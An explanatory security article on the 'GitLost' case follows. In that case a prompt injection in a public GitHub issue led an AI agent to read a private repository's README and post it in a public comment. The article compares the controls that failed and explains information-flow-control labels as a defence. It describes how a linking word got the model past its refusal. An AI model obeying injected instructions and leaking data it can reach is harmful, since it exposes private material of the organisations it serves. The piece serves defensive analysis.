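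The private README held only a title and a few words, so the test exposed nothing of value. But the agent could have fetched a longer file in the same way. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the researchers also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README.

The configuration Levi published looks careful. The agent's job had read-only permissions, GitHub's MCP server ran in read-only mode, and the only declared write was a comment. The settings at the top of the workflow file don't mention a second repository. A separate credential gave the agent access to `testlocal`. ipenewsletter describes it as an optional personal access token that could read every repository in the organisation. A colleague who reviewed only the workflow file could easily have missed this access.

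Levi tried several variations before the attack worked and doesn't give a success rate. The test shows that this leak is possible, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

### What each control did

| Control | In Noma's test | What would have prevented this leak |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger gate | Assigning the issue started the run | A maintainer who read the issue and refused to assign it |
| Author filter | The issue's text reached the agent, for reasons Noma didn't explain | A strict floor, if an outsider wrote the issue and the agent could read it only through filtered tools |
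| Token scope | The token covered `testlocal` | A token for `poc` alone |
| Repository lock | The tools accepted `testlocal` | `allowed-repos` set to `"current"` or `"public"` |
| Read-only agent with a comment output | The agent changed nothing itself, and the workflow posted one comment | An output that only people with access to `testlocal` could read |
| Credential isolation and firewall | The agent had no need to steal a token or contact another website | Nothing, because the attack used only permitted tools |
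| Model-based guardrail | The model refused some versions of the request and obeyed another | A refusal every time, which nobody can guarantee |

Accounts differ on how the run started. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the issue, while MCP.Directory's analysis of Levi's test says the researchers assigned it themselves. The difference matters because a stranger can't normally assign issues. Noma says an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, which is true if an automation assigns every new issue and the workflow accepts that automation as a caller. If a maintainer assigns issues by hand, the attacker also needs the maintainer to overlook the strange request in the issue. Levi reports the same result with other triggers, but doesn't explain how the workflow checked the caller in those tests.

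It is less clear why the author filter didn't remove the issue. The published configuration doesn't show which minimum integrity level was used, because the workflow fills in that value when it runs. Three explanations are plausible. An account that owned the repository may have written the issue, in which case the filter would have correctly treated the text as `approved`. The level may have been low enough to admit text from strangers. Or the workflow may have put the issue's text directly into the prompt, which the filter doesn't check.

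If the repository's owner wrote the issue, the test doesn't show that a stranger's issue would have passed the same filter. However, an organisation that wants an agent to answer the public has to let it read what the public writes, so a stranger could probably reach many workflows of this kind.

The published settings don't include `allowed-repos`, the repository lock, so its default of `"all"` applied. Either a narrower token or a narrower `allowed-repos` setting would have kept the agent from reading the README, even if every other control had failed.

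The sources also disagree about which model-based guardrail failed. Levi says that one ordinary linking word led the model to reframe its output instead of refusing. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) says that the guardrail belonged to GitHub Copilot and refused the standalone request, but that the extra word made the request look like part of a task already under way. However, the published configuration names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, not Copilot. MCP.Directory blames the separate detection job that examines proposed comments.

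Levi's description fits the agent's own model better than the detection job, which doesn't answer requests. The detection job evidently didn't stop the comment either, but Levi doesn't report what it concluded. Newer models resist injection better than Opus 4.6 did, so an attacker might need more attempts today, but no number of attempts would work with `allowed-repos` set to `"current"`.

### Whether GitLost is a vulnerability

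Noma called GitLost a critical vulnerability, and SecurityWeek repeated the description in *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, published by DevOps.com, Levi attributes the problem to a mismatch between who grants the agent's permissions and who supplies its input. An organisation gives the agent access to many repositories so that it has enough context, but anyone who can open an issue can feed it text.

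Several developers rejected this reading in comments on Levi's test issue. They pointed out that the researchers had created a token with access to private repositories and given it to an agent that answered public issues. One, ylemkimon, quoted GitHub's documentation, which advises operators to grant access only to the repositories a workflow needs. Expert Insights similarly blamed a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that attackers could bypass through the wording of their requests.

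The critics are right about the cause, since GitHub's code had no flaw that gave the agent extra access and the default credentials could not have read `testlocal`. But treating the configuration as a trick is unfair to Noma, because a researcher has to set up the conditions of an attack to demonstrate it. The importance of the attack depends on how many organisations have set up something similar, and nobody has published a count. Rojas notes that GitHub hasn't even disclosed how widely people use Agentic Workflows.

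GitHub encourages uses that require broad access. When it announced the public preview in June 2026, it quoted an executive at the car retailer Carvana who praised the product for "changes that span multiple repositories". A company that wants to make such changes will probably add a token like Noma's. If it doesn't separate its workflows carefully, it may use the same token in a workflow that reads strangers' issues.

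In the Hacker News discussion of Levi's report, the commenter jakewins compared the set-up to running outsiders' pull requests in an automated build that has access to secrets. jakewins argued that if such a build leaks something, whoever configured it is at fault. The comparison is apt, but it also suggests a safeguard GitHub could add. GitHub already withholds ordinary Actions secrets from workflows that Dependabot starts. It could likewise make operators name each private repository before an agent in a public repository may read it.

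### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing, and SiliconANGLE reports that GitHub knew publication was coming. Noma didn't expect a code change to solve the problem and proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's July report, GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from The Register. GitLost had no CVE, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw, when MCP.Directory wrote about it that month.

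The default that mattered most, the one for `allowed-repos`, stayed the same. In September 2026, GitHub's documentation still listed it as `"all"` when an operator leaves the setting out. Neither Rojas's account of the general release in October nor GitHub's project home page in November mentions a new default.

GitHub claims on that home page that six security layers "prevent agents from leaking private data", and a diagram shows the layers cutting all three parts of the lethal trifecta. But private data in the diagram means secrets and credentials. The README of `testlocal` was neither, and isolating the token did not protect it. GitHub also says on the page that custom steps and integrations need separate review. InfoQ's description, that the protections depend on how each workflow is configured, is closer to what happened in Noma's test.

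### Comparing where data came from with where it is going

In Noma's test, separate controls limited what the agent could read and what it could write. No control checked whether the comment contained text from a place its readers weren't allowed to see. Information flow control makes that check by attaching labels to data and to the agent. A program outside the model compares the labels before each read or write.

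GitHub Next uses decentralised information flow control, in which every agent and every item of data has two labels. The secrecy label records where data came from, and the integrity label records how far people have vouched for it. Each label is a set of tags. For example, a file in `billing` has the secrecy label {billing}, and a public issue in `app` has an empty secrecy label, written {}.

Write S for a secrecy label and I for an integrity label. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The rules are:

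- **Reading:** S(resource) ⊆ S(agent), and I(agent) ⊆ I(resource).
- **Writing:** S(agent) ⊆ S(resource), and I(resource) ⊆ I(agent).

An agent labelled {billing} may read a file in `billing`, because {billing} ⊆ {billing}. If it then tries to comment on a public issue in `app`, the program blocks the comment, because the writing rule requires {billing} ⊆ {}, which is false. The program doesn't check the comment's wording, and the agent is still labelled {billing} even if it has translated the file into French or reduced it to a single number.

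The table applies the secrecy rule for writing to the running example. The agent's token must also permit each write.

| Agent's secrecy label | Public issue in `app`, {} | Issue in `billing`, {billing} | Issue in `keys`, {keys} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| {billing} | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| {keys} | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| {billing, keys} | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

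The secrecy rule blocks all 18 routes in the original example because each ends in a public place. This holds even when the agent can read both private repositories and obeys every instruction in a stranger's issue. The rule also works when the agent reads `billing` in the morning and a hostile issue in the afternoon, because the label records the earlier read.

The rule would also have stopped GitLost. An agent with an empty label couldn't have read the README of `testlocal`, and an agent with the label {testlocal} couldn't have commented on the public issue.

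The integrity rules work in the other direction. An agent whose integrity label is {approved} can't read a stranger's issue, which has an empty integrity label, because {approved} ⊆ {} is false. This is the author filter described earlier, expressed with sets. The integrity rule for writing stops a triage agent from copying a stranger's words into a summary that other agents treat as `approved`, which the author filter doesn't prevent. A triage agent that accepts text from anyone has an empty integrity label, so it can't write anything that counts as `approved`.

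Information flow control can close the cross-repository path only if the program checks every way data can leave. A command line with its own `gh` login, or a run summary that outsiders can read, would need labels too. The labels also have to stay accurate, so a repository's label must change when the repository switches between private and public.

### Labels fixed in advance and labels that grow

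Under GitHub Next's reading rule, an agent can read from a repository only if the agent's secrecy label contains that repository's tag. If the operator fixes the label before the run, that choice limits which repositories the agent can read. A system can instead start the agent with an empty label and add each repository's tag as the agent reads from it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labels of this second kind. When an agent combines material from several sources, the restrictions on every source apply to the result. The table shows one session under each approach, in which a maintainer asks the agent to sort an issue in `app`, look for the cause in `billing` and report back.

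| Step | Fixed at {} | Fixed at {billing} | Growing from {} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue in `app` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Add a label to the issue in `app` | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Read a file in `billing` | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed; the label becomes {billing} |
| Open an issue in `billing` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Comment on the issue in `app` | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

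Private code can't reach `app` in any of the three columns, but they block different work. An agent fixed at {} can't investigate the cause. An agent fixed at {billing} can't add even a "bug" label to a public issue, whether or not it opens a private file. That restriction also removes the covert channel through labels described earlier.

A growing label permits the most work here, but the order of the steps matters. If the agent opens `billing` first, it can't add the "bug" label afterwards. Promising to ignore what it read doesn't remove the tag it picked up from `billing`, because the program can't determine which parts of the conversation influenced the model's output. A long session therefore tends to lose the ability to write in public. As with a repository lock, the maintainer can start a fresh session for the public part.

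The final comment is the most serious loss. Suppose the agent finds that the bug comes from a rounding error in `billing` and tries to tell the reporter that a fix is on the way. Both systems that let the agent read the private code would block this comment because it depends on that code, even though the comment itself may be harmless. A person has to decide that it can be public and post it. No published figures show how often this would happen in real repositories.

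### Recording who may read something

Some of the work is blocked because the labels are coarse. An agent labelled {billing, keys} can't write to either private repository, even if the same people can read both. Microsoft avoids this by letting a label list the people who may read an item.

In Microsoft's email example, an agent reads one message that Alex and Priya can see and another that Alex and Marco can see. Only Alex can see both, so the agent can't send Marco a reply based on both messages without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on the first message, the agent could reply to him without asking.

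The same method works for repositories. Suppose the maintainer, Ana and Ben can all read `billing`, but only the maintainer and Ana can read `keys`. An agent that has read both can write in `keys`, because everyone who can read `keys` can also read `billing`. It can't write in `billing`, because Ben would see material from `keys`. With repository tags, the program would block both writes. But the program has to look up who belongs to each repository and keep the lists current.

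Cruder labels are easier to add but block more actions. For tools that supply no labels, Microsoft suggests treating results as private whenever the tool requires a login. If an issue tracker requires a login for everything, even its public issues would be labelled private, so an agent that read a public bug report there couldn't reply to it.

### Microsoft's policy for coding agents

Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server. The server labels files and issues from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories "private" and "trusted". Users turn the labels on with the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels`. The application that runs the agent has to read the labels and enforce a policy, because the labels don't block anything by themselves.

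GitHub's command-line tool, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for this, which users turn on with the flag `FIDES_IFC`. FIDES is also the name of a research project on information flow control for AI agents, which GitHub Next cites as similar to its own work. Copilot CLI keeps one label for the whole conversation, updates it after every tool result and checks it before later tool calls.

Microsoft illustrates the policy with the attack Invariant Labs published in 2025. After the agent has read a stranger's public issue and a private file, its label is both untrusted and private, and the policy stops it from posting in public. The policy is looser than GitHub Next's secrecy rule, which blocks the post whether or not a stranger's text was involved.

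| What the agent has read | Comment in `app` under GitHub Next's secrecy rule | Comment in `app` under the policy Microsoft describes |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue in `app` | Allowed | Allowed |
| A file in `billing` | Blocked | Allowed |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked, or sent to a person for review |

The looser policy allows useful work that a stricter one would interrupt. For example, a maintainer can ask the agent to turn the change history of `billing` into a public announcement, and the agent can post it without interruption. This is allowed because no outsider has had a chance to influence the request, so the maintainer presumably meant it.

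That reasoning depends on the "trusted" label being right, but text written by outsiders also gets into private repositories. Suppose the release notes in one of Dependabot's pull requests to `billing` contain an injected instruction to post the pricing code in `app`. Everything the agent has read comes from a private repository, so it is labeled "private" and "trusted", and the policy as Microsoft describes it would allow the post. GitHub Next's secrecy rule would still block it.

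The review step also weakens the guarantee, because a hurried user can approve a leak that the policy would otherwise have blocked. Microsoft argues that its dialogs can be more useful than ordinary confirmation prompts because they can show the untrusted source and the people who would gain access. It also argues that users would see fewer of them, since they appear only when the labels conflict. Both points are reasonable, but a policy with a review step reduces the chance of a leak without ruling it out.

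Copilot CLI's coverage is limited too. It enforces the policy for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server and doesn't yet support other MCP servers. An operator therefore can't assume it will stop an agent from sending a file through a chat service connected to the same session.

### Reading a stranger's issue without trusting it

A growing label creates another problem for triage. Once the agent reads a stranger's issue, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and if the agent later reads a private file in it, the agent can no longer post any public reply.

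Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, can delay this by storing untrusted text in a variable instead of showing it to the main model. The main model can then query a second, quarantined model about the text. It can also open the text directly, but then the main model's label changes to untrusted as usual.

Suppose the main model has to determine whether a report in `app` concerns payments. The quarantined model reads the report and can answer only "yes" or "no". An injection in the report might cause a wrong answer, but it can't pass the main model an instruction to open `billing`. Microsoft says restricting answers this way leaves attackers little room to manipulate the agent's actions. This method suits questions with a few possible answers. An agent that needs the full error message to fix a bug will still have to open the text or accept a longer answer, which gives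 an attacker more room.

### Why GitHub's gateway didn't stop the comment

The gateway in GitHub Agentic Workflows already attaches secrecy labels to data from private repositories, but GitHub Next acknowledges that the gateway doesn't yet enforce them. GitHub Next plans to add enforcement so that an agent working in a private repository can't expose the repository's contents through a public tool.

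The gateway's documentation seems to contradict this. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's April README, says that the gateway's policies address leaks of private data as well as integrity, and that its guards enforce secrecy labels on each request. Each destination for an agent's output has an `accept` list, and the gateway allows a write only if the agent's secrecy tags match that list.

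The way GitHub fills in the list explains why both statements can be accurate. The README derives `accept` from the repositories the agent is allowed to read:

| Repositories the agent may read | What the output accepts |
|---|---|
| `"all"` or `"public"` | `*`, meaning anything |
| `acme/billing` | Data labelled private to `acme/billing` |
| `acme/*` | Data labelled private to `acme` |

The asterisk makes the comparison succeed whatever tags the agent has. The code documentation on pkg.go.dev says that outputs use it to accept writes from agents "with any secrecy". The configuration in Levi's test had an asterisk in this position. The secrecy check therefore can't fail when an operator leaves out `allowed-repos`.

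A more specific list wouldn't help much either. Suppose a workflow in `app` may read `acme/app` and `acme/billing`, and its output is a comment on a public issue. Under the README's mapping, that comment may include data labelled private to `billing`, because the agent is allowed to read `billing`. The check compares the agent's label with what the agent may read, but the writing rule requires comparing it with who can read the destination, so the correct list for a public comment would be empty.

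GitHub could therefore enforce the rule without new labels. It would have to set `accept` based on the visibility of the repository that receives the comment, and then decide what to do about workflows that depend on the permissive setting. Some of those would stop working, including harmless ones that read a private repository and post a general status message in a public one.

The October release may have changed this. Rojas reports, citing other coverage, that it added "enclaves" designed to prevent data leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Rojas doesn't say whether an enclave compares secrecy labels with the destination or only separates one repository's data from another's. In November, GitHub's home page listed sandboxing, credential isolation, integrity filtering, threat detection and safe outputs among its six layers, along with compile-time workflow checks. It did not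 list secrecy enforcement.
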